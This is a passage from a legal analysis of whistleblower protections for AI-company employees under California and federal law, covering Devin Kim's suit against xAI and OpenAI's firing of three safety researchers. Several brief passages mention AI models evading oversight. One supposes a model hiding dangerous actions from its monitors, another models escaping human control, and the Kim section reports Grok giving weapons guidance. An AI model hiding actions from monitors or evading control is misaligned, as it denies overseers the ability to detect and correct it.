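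Several good reasons support that choice. The hack didn't fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI could have defended an SB 53 claim by arguing over which of its documents counts as its legal framework and what that document requires, as it did in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. Under the UCL, the state can use any misleading public statement, ask for penalties that add up across many statements, and ask for changes to how OpenAI works.

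Public nuisance lets the state bring a claim about the danger itself, which neither the UCL's fraudulent branch nor SB 53 does. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. California courts have applied the doctrine to dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for interior use while knowing it was harmful.

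Maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, so an employee could in theory report a sufficiently dangerous practice as a violation of law without identifying any false statement. That would come close to solving the problem that the "right to warn" signers described. But no court seems to have held that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance, so an employee who relied on this alone would be taking a big risk.

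### Whether the public counts as consumers

A developer would have a fairly weak defense against the FTC or the Attorney General if it argued that consumer law protects buyers, while a safety framework is addressed to everyone. Customers read public statements too, and neither enforcer has to find a particular customer who relied on one. Under the UCL, the statement only has to be likely to deceive the public.

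The ban on unfair practices can also protect people who never dealt with the company. Neovi's website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that the company had injured those strangers, though they weren't its customers. Hugging Face's users could make a similar argument if an AI company's careless testing exposed their data.

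The objection is stronger on materiality. Many chatbot subscribers would keep paying if they learned that the developer had skipped a biological-weapons test on a research model. The FTC treats safety claims as material, but a developer could reply that this applies to the safety of the product the customer buys, not to public safety. A hospital or government agency with its own safety rules is more likely to care about the skipped test. An employee who knows that a customer asked about the test should mention it.

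Courts applying California law have been unwilling to make companies volunteer information about harm to other people. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a customer argued that Mars should have disclosed child labour in its supply chain on its chocolate labels. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because Mars had made no false claim on the subject and the child labour, however terrible, didn't affect how the chocolate worked as chocolate. A developer that skipped a test and said nothing about it would rely on this case, but a developer that claimed to have run the test couldn't.

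The requirement to have lost money is a significant barrier for private plaintiffs. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted that people who bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they wouldn't have bought them without the label. A business that chose a model because of a safety claim could make the same argument, but someone who only fears an AI catastrophe could not, because they haven't lost any money yet.

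### Safety claims as puffery

Consumer law, like securities law, excludes puffery. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is almost certainly puffery. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which Florida quotes, is probably puffery too, because hardly anyone would take it literally.

California's case depends on statements that fall between vague praise and specific factual claims. "Robust monitoring" sounds like praise, but a court could ask whether anyone was monitoring the models at all. An assurance of constant oversight is easier to disprove, since a few days without it would contradict the claim. Context can also make a vague word more definite. Readers will reasonably expect more when a company calls its test environment "secure" in a technical report than when it uses the same word in an advertisement.

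Developers have a good puffery defence for much of the safety language on their home pages, but not for a system card that lists which tests they ran. An employee who wants to report deception should therefore quote the most specific sentence available and leave out the slogans.

### Corporate statements as protected speech

The most serious objection is that the First Amendment may protect safety reports. It strongly protects speech about publicly debated issues such as AI risk, including speech by companies. Misleading commercial speech, mainly advertising and similar statements, gets no such protection. The outcome therefore depends on whether a safety report counts as commercial speech or as speech about a public issue.

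The leading California case, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), began when critics accused Nike of using sweatshops. Nike defended its factories' working conditions in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university leaders. Marc Kasky, an activist who claimed no personal loss, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), alleging that many of Nike's factual claims were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate.

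The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Nike's statements were commercial speech. It considered whether the speaker was in business, whether the speaker was addressing customers or people likely to influence them, and whether the message made factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations. The court did not decide whether Nike's claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the case. Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories.

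A system card fits this test quite well. The developer is a business, it usually publishes the card with a product that it wants people to use, and it knows that journalists and corporate buyers will repeat what the card says. Whether an evaluation took place is a fact about the developer's own operations. A chief executive's essay on whether AI could end civilisation, or a call for new legislation, is much closer to ordinary public debate.

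Later rulings point in both directions. In *Serova v. Sony Music* (2022), a fan alleged that Sony had sold an album as Michael Jackson's although another singer had recorded some of the vocals. The California Supreme Court held that Sony's claims about the singer were commercial speech, even though they concerned a work of art and Sony said it couldn't have known the truth for certain. A court could likewise treat a developer's claim about its testing as commercial speech, even if the developer had repeated the claim without verifying it.

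In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that these reports probably weren't commercial speech because they forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A developer could make the same argument about reporting its estimate of catastrophic risk, which involves a good deal of judgment, but the argument would be much harder to make about reporting whether a test took place on a particular date.

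Digital-rights groups have raised a free-speech objection to the FTC's proposed statement. EFF (2026) argued that it would make the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. That is a reasonable concern about regulating a model's output, but it doesn't apply to a company's factual claims about its own tests.

Nike's supporters also warned that the ruling would make companies say less, and Nike did withhold its next corporate responsibility report and didn't publish another until 2005. AI developers could likewise cut system cards down to what the law requires, which would leave their employees with fewer false statements to report. SB 53's publication duties now limit how much large developers can cut.

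Kasky couldn't bring his case today because he had lost no money, but the Attorney General still could. The Attorney General also has a procedural advantage, because California's special motion for quickly dismissing suits that target public debate doesn't apply to enforcement actions by public prosecutors.

### No protection for the employee in the FTC Act

An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who gave the FTC proof of a false safety claim this winter would be helping an active investigation. If the company fired them for it, the FTC Act would not protect them, because it contains no general rule against retaliation. The FTC also has no equivalent of the SEC's whistleblower award programme.

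The Sarbanes-Oxley Act fills only part of the gap because its list of reportable violations doesn't include the FTC Act or state consumer law. An employee of a listed company would have to show that the deception also looked like wire fraud or investor fraud. That is plausible if the company lied to win a contract, but much less so if it published a misleading safety page that was free to read.

The UCL doesn't protect employees from retaliation either. It gives them a violation to report, but they need a separate employment statute to protect them for reporting it. In California, that statute is usually Labor Code section 1102.5. It covers violations of both state and federal law, so an employee could cite the UCL and section 5 in the same complaint.

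## How California law protects the employee, tested on dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of any state or federal statute, so it can protect an employee whichever statute a broken safety commitment violates. If an engineer emailed their manager that the company had broken its SB 53 framework, made a false claim to customers and told investors a half-truth, the section would cover all three reports. It would not cover a statement that said only that the model is dangerous.

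### What section 1102.5 requires

The section protects nearly all employees in California, whatever their job, but only if they report to a recipient it lists. They can go to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. They can also give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. Journalists and nonprofits aren't on the list. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent.

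The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation, but doesn't have to name the law. Christopher Ross, a prosecutor in Riverside County, told his superiors that they should drop a murder case against a defendant he thought was innocent. In 2019 a California appeals court let his retaliation claim proceed, although he had never told his superiors which law they would break by continuing the prosecution.

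A report is also protected if the recipient already knows about the violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a nightclub worker had made a protected disclosure when she complained about unpaid wages to the owner, who already knew about them. A safety researcher therefore doesn't lose protection just because the manager they tell is the one who decided to skip the test.

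Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most safety researchers. It covers people who refuse to take part in illegal conduct, and people fired because the company believes they may report something later. Under the current text published by FindLaw, a new employer can't punish someone for a report they made at their last job.

Independent contractors have no protection, although frontier developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, with many exceptions, so someone labeled a contractor who works full-time on a developer's safety team might still be able to use the section. A tester who works for an outside firm is protected only against that firm, and the developer can still cancel the firm's contract.

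### Proving why the company fired someone

Companies seldom admit that they fired someone for complaining, so the rules of proof matter a great deal. California's rules are in section 1102.6, and the leading case on them is *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), which is unrelated to the *Lawson* case about Fidelity's contractors.

Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through a chain of home-improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint in shades that no customer had ordered, so that PPG wouldn't have to buy back the unsold stock. He refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal judge ruled for PPG under an older test, which required Lawson to show that the company's explanation was a pretext. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) reports that the California Supreme Court said courts must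 use section 1102.6 instead.

That section works much like the Sarbanes-Oxley rule in *Murray v. UBS*. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If a researcher had missed several deadlines and had also reported a missing biological-weapons test, the developer would have to show that it would have fired the researcher for the missed deadlines alone, not just that the deadlines were a real problem.

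Section 98.6 of the Labor Code can help the employee even more. It covers the same reports, and since 2024 courts have had to presume retaliation if the company acts against the employee within 90 days of a report. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence.

### What an employee can recover

An employee who wins can get their job back, lost pay and other damages, and legal costs. The company may also have to pay the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The Institute for Law & AI calls this meagre compared with SB 53's $1 million cap for other violations. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that. The employee's own lawsuit is the more serious deterrent, especially if the dismissal cost them unvested shares.

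The employee can usually add a claim that California's courts created, wrongful termination in violation of public policy. It allows damages for emotional distress and sometimes punitive damages. The employee has to show that the dismissal violated a fundamental policy already in a constitution, statute or regulation.

In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), Richard Green, an aircraft parts inspector, complained to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aircraft safety regulations expressed such a policy. His case is about as close as precedent comes to that of the employee who notices a missing safety test, but aviation regulators had written the inspection rules, whereas an AI developer mostly writes its own.

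Reporting a danger isn't enough to support this claim. In 2007 a California appeals court overturned a jury verdict for a teacher who had reported a football coach for recommending a protein supplement to a student. No law prohibited the recommendation, even if it was unwise.

### The extra protection for safety staff

SB 53 filled part of that gap by adding section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. According to the text published by FindLaw, the section protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees keep their right under section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53.

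| Report to the Attorney General, with reasonable cause | Covered employee | Other employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer broke its SB 53 framework | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| The developer misled investors or customers | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A specific catastrophic danger, but no violation | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
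| A serious danger below SB 53's catastrophic threshold, and no violation | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

It is unclear which employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. An employee who isn't sure would do better to identify a violation to report, because then their job title doesn't matter.

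Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee authorized to investigate or correct the problem. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports but isn't on this list. A covered employee who sent the office evidence of a danger, but not of a violation, would have no protection. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress.

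Employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The institute says that outside channels carry no confidentiality requirement, but the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the first review of a call.

Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give whoever made a report monthly updates and, as in Illinois, inform officers and directors every quarter. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. The stricter standard matters because anonymity is easy to lose in a small team. If five people work on biological risk and one of them reports a missing test, their manager can probably guess who it was.

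Developers must also notify staff of these rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the notice must go to all employees, but the statute requires notice only to covered employees. An engineer on a product team might therefore never hear that they can report a breach of the framework.

Frontier developers may not use a policy or contract to stop covered employees from making the reports that these sections protect. An exit agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI couldn't lawfully stop a covered employee from contacting the Attorney General, though section 1107.1 doesn't stop a company from restricting what that employee tells the press.

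The burden of proof is the same as in *Lawson*. An employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order before trial, perhaps to get their job back, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal is frightening colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Section 1107.1 contains no penalty of its own, so someone who reported only a danger may not even get the $10,000 penalty.

### Devin Kim's complaint against xAI

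The first prominent AI safety case to test these rules relies only on the older ones. Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. The company fired him on September 15, 2025, and he sued xAI and its new owner, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on June 9, 2026. His lawyers' complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), gives his side of the story.

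Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI devoted too few resources to safety. In January 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he asked for stronger biological-risk evaluations and for training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless".

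That same month, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time. He had been studying how Grok treated different racial groups, and in August he sent xAI's legal department a written report that Grok discriminated against some of them. On Friday, September 12, he briefed Elon Musk on the project. The following Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and fired him, shortly before he was due to present the findings to the company's leaders.

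Most of what Kim describes is a disagreement about how much safety work xAI should do. To bring it under section 1102.5, his lawyers had to present it as a series of reports of illegal conduct, so they match each warning to a law that xAI might have broken.

| What Kim says he warned about or believed | Law named in the complaint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grok could explain how to make bombs or biological weapons. | A federal crime of teaching people to make such weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B) | The teacher must know that the person intends a violent crime. |
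| Grok discriminated against some racial groups. | California Government Code section 11549.63 | The section declares what "should" happen in an act about state agencies. |
| xAI neglected safety, and its models spread misinformation. | The UCL | Neglect has to amount to an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. |
| xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. | The Consumers Legal Remedies Act, and the UCL | The complaint quotes no such claim to consumers. |

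The weapons law fits badly because the federal provision requires actual knowledge, while Kim's lawyers write that xAI would be giving the information to people it "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. A general awareness that some of a chatbot's millions of users are dangerous probably isn't enough. It would be different if Kim had shown his manager a conversation in which a user announced an attack, Grok helped, and xAI knew about it and let the user continue.

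The Government Code section is easier to use for the wrongful termination claim than for a claim under section 1102.5. It declares that nobody should suffer discrimination through the design or use of AI, and that new AI technology needs guardrails against risks including bioterrorism and bias. A company can hardly violate such a declaration, but a judge might accept it as evidence of California's public policy.

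Consumer deception seems the most promising of Kim's theories, because a false claim about a product can be illegal even if the product hurts nobody. Kim's August report was also specific and in writing. But his lawyers don't say when he told a manager that xAI was misleading customers, and they would need to identify a public claim that his findings contradicted. Under *Ross*, he wouldn't have had to mention the Consumers Legal Remedies Act at the time.

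One allegation in the complaint is much closer to a conventional report of wrongdoing. Kim says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. But Kim doesn't say that he reported this, and section 1102.5 covers only American law. He also doesn't mention the dispute that month over xAI's MASK honesty limit.

### Whether a "virtually guaranteed" violation counts

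Kim's lawyers write that he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That complaint is about future conduct, but section 1102.5 protects reports of information that "discloses a violation". The part of the section on refusing to take part covers activity that "would result in" a violation, which shows that lawmakers knew how to write about future conduct. A court that compared the two phrases could easily conclude that the protection for disclosures doesn't cover predictions.

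The California Supreme Court seems not to have settled whether the law protects employees who report a violation they predict. The argument for protecting them is that they would otherwise have to wait until the harm had happened. The US Labor Department's review board accepted this argument under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), protecting employees who reasonably believed that a violation was likely and about to happen. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but they might find it persuasive.

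Even then, Kim's lawyers would need something more definite than "virtually guaranteed". Suppose an employee writes, "On Friday we will publish a report that says we ran the biological test, and we didn't run it." That is also a prediction, but it identifies the act, date and false statement, and the company has probably already drafted the report. "If we keep neglecting safety, we will end up breaking the law" identifies none of these. An employee could add that sentence to almost any complaint about a tight budget, and in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012) a California appeals court held that ordinary disagreements about policy don't count as whistleblowing.

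In June 2026, Kim's lawyers described his warnings using the phrase "virtually guaranteed", but they don't quote a 2025 email in which he used those words or anything similar. If he wrote at the time that Grok's behaviour was illegal, that email would be stronger evidence than the whole paragraph in the complaint.

Kim's stronger argument is that some violations were already under way. His tests had found that the current model discriminated, and people were using it. If that discrimination was illegal, or if xAI was telling customers that the model was fair, he was reporting an ongoing violation. He would need the court to focus on the August report and treat the earlier warnings as background.

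### Why the date of the dismissal matters

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after xAI fired Kim, and the law didn't take effect until January. Courts normally judge a dismissal by the law in force on the day it happened, so Kim can't use section 1107.1. Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect him either, because xAI was still a private company.

If xAI had fired him a year later, after the same conversations, his legal position on the biological weapons concerns would have been much stronger. He worked full time on the safety team and collected data on catastrophic risks, so he would probably have counted as a covered employee. He could then have reported the danger itself, without predicting a crime. He would still have needed to be specific. Test results showing that Grok gave expert-level help with anthrax would very likely have met the standard, but a complaint about too few safety staff would not.

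He could also have compared xAI's conduct with its safety framework. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI listed xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one, which would mean it had no duty to publish a framework. The listing was probably a mistake, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates and xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, so its revenue counts too.

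SB 53 would not have protected him for complaining about racial bias, because biased answers aren't a catastrophic risk. That part of the case would depend on consumer and discrimination law, no matter when xAI had fired him.

### xAI's defence and the state of the case

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report. A case filed in June would not normally reach trial by December, so Kim's allegations are best treated as one side of a dispute.

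The obvious defence is that Kim wanted more safety work than his supervisor did but never reported a violation. If the court accepts this, Ba's reasons for firing him hardly matter to the section 1102.5 claim.

If Kim gets past that point, xAI can argue that the project really wasn't working out. It can add that he had complained for nine months before it fired him, and that it had let him work on safety full time during those months. Kim can answer that he briefed Musk and Ba fired him one working day later. The August report and the September briefing also fall within the 90-day window for the presumption in section 98.6, which is probably why his lawyers included a separate claim under that section.

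Kim also says that Ba kept changing his explanation for the dismissal, which courts often treat as a sign that an employer is hiding its real reason. Kim's source for part of this is Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who argued with Ba about the dismissal. xAI's lawyers will probably question Hendrycks's neutrality as a witness, because he founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that made Kim its president shortly before Kim sued. Kim's reports to Ba, Musk and the legal department are also safer to rely on than anything he reported to Hendrycks, because an outside adviser may be neither Kim's superior nor an "employee" with authority to investigate.

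Kim also alleges in his complaint that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. A second motive doesn't defeat the retaliation claim, because his reports only have to be a contributing factor in the firing.

### What OpenAI and the three researchers say

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

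OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer when reporters asked which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

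The researchers replied on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each gives a different account of what happened.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He says that policies for the investigation were still "being developed in real time" and that he tried to follow them.
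- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says board members and executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

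The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI could sincerely have believed that the researchers broke its confidentiality rules, and the researchers could sincerely have believed that the rules allowed what they did. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face hack. That is harder to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting.

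The larger difficulty under section 1102.5 is that neither side describes a report of illegal conduct. The letter is about openness, outside auditors and the ability to monitor models, and an employee can be right about all three without having reported a violation.

All three had also posted on X in September, supporting a slowdown in frontier development or discussing other safety concerns. Public posts aren't protected reports, but sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers from punishing employees for political activity, which courts have interpreted to include supporting a cause. Little suggests that the three were dismissed for these posts. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing AI development, and OpenAI evidently didn't fire most of them.

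### Whether telling METR could be a protected disclosure

California law probably wouldn't protect a disclosure from Korbak to METR. METR is a private nonprofit, not a government agency, and its staff had no authority over Korbak and weren't his fellow employees. Section 1107.1 doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients either.

A lawyer could argue that METR had the same function as the employees the statute describes, who can "investigate, discover, or correct" a violation, because OpenAI had given it authority to investigate. Sam Altman had also promised in September to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. But the statute requires "another employee", and such access doesn't make someone an employee, so a judge would have to read the text very broadly to accept the argument.

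"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is part of an employee's job, so this doesn't affect whether he is protected. If he could first prove that he had made a protected report to someone other than METR, showing that OpenAI had authorised the conversations might help him by making OpenAI's explanation less convincing.

He might have done that in two ways, though nothing public shows that he did either. He could have told a manager that OpenAI was giving METR a misleading account of the hack, an account that might have violated SB 53's ban on false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Or he could have refused a manager's instruction to give METR false information. The law would protect the report to the manager or the refusal, even though it did not protect the conversation with METR.

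This is rather awkward for California's approach to AI safety. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and OpenAI has promised to give assessors access. But no statute protects employees who work with those assessors for what they tell them, so they have to rely on the company's own rules about what they may share.

### If the recipient had been the Attorney General

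Korbak could have had much better protection if he had sent the same information to California's Attorney General, who plainly counts as a government agency under section 1102.5 and is named in section 1107.1. OpenAI could not then have used its confidentiality policy to justify punishing him for the report. A federal trade secrets law would also have protected him from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. That law has no such exception for disclosures to an evaluator like METR.

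He would still have needed something reportable, and the state's later suit suggests a possible example. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If an employee had told the Attorney General in September that OpenAI's public account left out most of the incidents, they would have had a decent argument that they were reporting a misleading statement, although an incomplete list isn't misleading in itself.

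Korbak, who was probably a covered employee, could also have reported a catastrophic danger without identifying a violation. Models that people can no longer monitor might eventually evade human control, which is one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. A report about the general decline in monitoring would probably be too vague, but test results showing that a particular model had started to hide dangerous actions from its monitors would be much more specific.

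Reporting to the right recipient wouldn't excuse everything an employee did in making the report. Someone who copied thousands of unrelated files could still be fired if the company proved that it would have fired anyone who did the same. Wang says she opened one email by mistake and admitted it within minutes. If she had made a protected report, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her for that anyway. That looks difficult, but OpenAI may give a different account of what happened.

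The Attorney General's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, and news of the dismissals came out the next day. No report links the two events, and OpenAI may well have decided on the dismissals before the subpoena arrived. Section 1102.5 would apply if OpenAI fired the researchers because it believed they might tell investigators about violations.

The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI says the researchers mishandled, which policies it applied, or what Korbak told METR. Nor does the public know whether any of the three had reported a violation to a manager or an agency before losing their jobs. The researchers mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

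A lawsuit could reveal much of this, because a court can order a company to hand over its investigation file. The researchers generally have two years to sue for wrongful termination and three years to sue under section 1102.5. If they signed arbitration agreements, though, most of the evidence might stay private.

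## Which AI risks these laws let an employee report

Most of what Devin Kim told xAI was that it neglected safety, and the researchers whom OpenAI fired wrote mainly about openness and outside auditing. Neither is a violation of law. Relying on legal hooks to cover complaints like theirs makes sense only if four things are true:

1. A serious AI risk usually comes with a broken promise or a false statement.
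2. An employee can see the mismatch between what the developer said and what it did.
3. Reporting the mismatch tells an authority about the danger.
4. The authority can then do something about it.

All four are true some of the time. The first is the least secure, because the developer decides what to promise.

### Whether serious risks come with broken promises

Several disputes from 2026 seem to support the first premise. In the Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI and in California's suit over the Hugging Face hack, critics compared a risk with the company's public statements. But outsiders can only make that comparison when a company has published something, so they would probably have missed any risk the company hadn't mentioned. Employees' complaints are a better test, though there are very few of them, and they fit the premise less well. Kim's lawyers, for example, had to search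 for laws that matched his warnings.

In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, the company also misrepresented its test results. Without the misrepresentation, the model would be just as dangerous, but an employee could report a violation only if the company's framework ruled out the release.

Developers also can't make promises about risks they haven't thought of. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled its practices illegal, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court didn't settle those sites' legal position until 2005. Companies write safety frameworks faster than courts decide cases, but even a year-old framework can miss new risks.

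A company can also withdraw a promise while the danger stays the same. If Anthropic had missed its safety thresholds in January 2026 and carried on anyway, it would have broken its voluntary promise to pause. By March it had dropped that promise, so the same conduct would no longer have been a breach.

### What an employee can see

Many employees can't see the mismatch because they know only what the company did or only what it reported. The engineer who knows that nobody ran the biological-weapons test may never read the risk report, and the lawyer who edits the report may assume that the test took place. Anthropic expressed different degrees of doubt about its acceleration threshold in its public and private risk reports, but only someone with access to both could have noticed. Employees who look for the missing information also risk discipline for opening documents they had no need to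 see.

The employee then has to know that they are allowed to report it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI company employee who knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached their confidentiality agreements. This is one anonymous survey answer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But SB 53 requires developers to notify only some of their safety staff of their rights, so some other employees probably don't know theirs.

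### How much of the danger a report conveys

Officials can't judge how dangerous a model is from a report that a test is missing. Running a test three days late and skipping a test on a very capable model both breach the framework, and officials with no other information can't tell which matters more.

The employee can fix much of this by reporting the missing test, which is the violation, and then explaining in the same letter what the previous model could do and why the team is worried about the new one.

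The extra paragraphs have weaker protection, though. The federal trade secrets law protects a disclosure to officials only if its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation, and a detailed account of a model's abilities might go beyond that purpose. Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the protection to information about significant risks to public welfare. Until it does, a cautious employee has a reason to leave out technical details unrelated to the missing test, even though officials may need those details most.

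### What the authority can do

An authority that receives a report of a violation can usually act, but its remedy may not reduce the danger. A company that has misled its investors can correct the statement, pay a penalty and continue using the model. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue only for a fine. The UCL is more useful because a court could order the developer to stop its unlawful practice, which might mean barring staff from using the model until somebody has tested it.

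Reporting a danger that involves no violation could achieve even less. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. When the institute wrote in early 2026, no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks.

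The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For now, though, a law that makes breaking a commitment a violation helps officials as well as employees, because the Attorney General can sue over the violation.

### Six changes to the skipped test

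In the original example, the developer skipped a test that its SB 53 framework promised and then claimed to have followed the framework, so all three hooks could apply. The table changes one important fact at a time and shows whether each hook would still protect a report to California's Attorney General. In every row, the developer is large and the witness has reasonable cause for what they report. The developer makes no false claim in the first four rows, but still claims to have run the test in the last two.

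| What changes | SB 53 | Securities law | Consumer-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer admits that it skipped the test | Yes | No | Probably, under the UCL's unlawful branch |
| It never promised the test | No | No | No |
| It lawfully dropped the promise first | No | No, unless it still shows investors the old claim | No, unless the old claim is still public |
| It publishes the danger and carries on | Only for covered safety staff | No | Doubtful |
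| The possible harm is below SB 53's threshold | Probably not | Yes, if the claim matters to investors | Yes, if the claim matters to customers |
| The witness is a contractor at an outside evaluator | No | Mostly no | No |

A developer that admits it skipped the test is no longer deceiving anyone, but it has still violated SB 53, which requires it to comply with its framework. This is the only row where SB 53 clearly covers something the older laws can't cover by themselves, since the UCL claim depends on the SB 53 violation.

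If a developer never promised to run a particular test, an employee has very little to report when the developer doesn't run it. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, and omitting one would be a violation, but the list doesn't include any particular test. The developer also hasn't told investors or customers anything false about the test. Covered safety staff can report a specific catastrophic danger, but without the test they may have no evidence of one.

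Dropping the promise has nearly the same effect. But if an executive announces that "we follow our published framework" during the 30 days before the company must publish the amended version, readers will think the test is still in place. An employee could report that statement as misleading under SB 53, even though skipping the test was lawful.

The fourth row describes a developer that runs the test, finds that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, publishes the result and releases the model anyway. If its framework allows this, the developer has not broken a promise. Covered safety staff can still report the danger itself. Other employees would have to argue that the practice is unfair under consumer law. That argument is stronger here than for a skipped test, because the developer's own result is evidence that harm is likely, but relying on it would still be risky.

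The test in the fifth row concerns a poison that might kill 30 people, too few to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The older laws set no minimum number of deaths, so a false claim about the test can still count as deceiving customers or investors under those laws.

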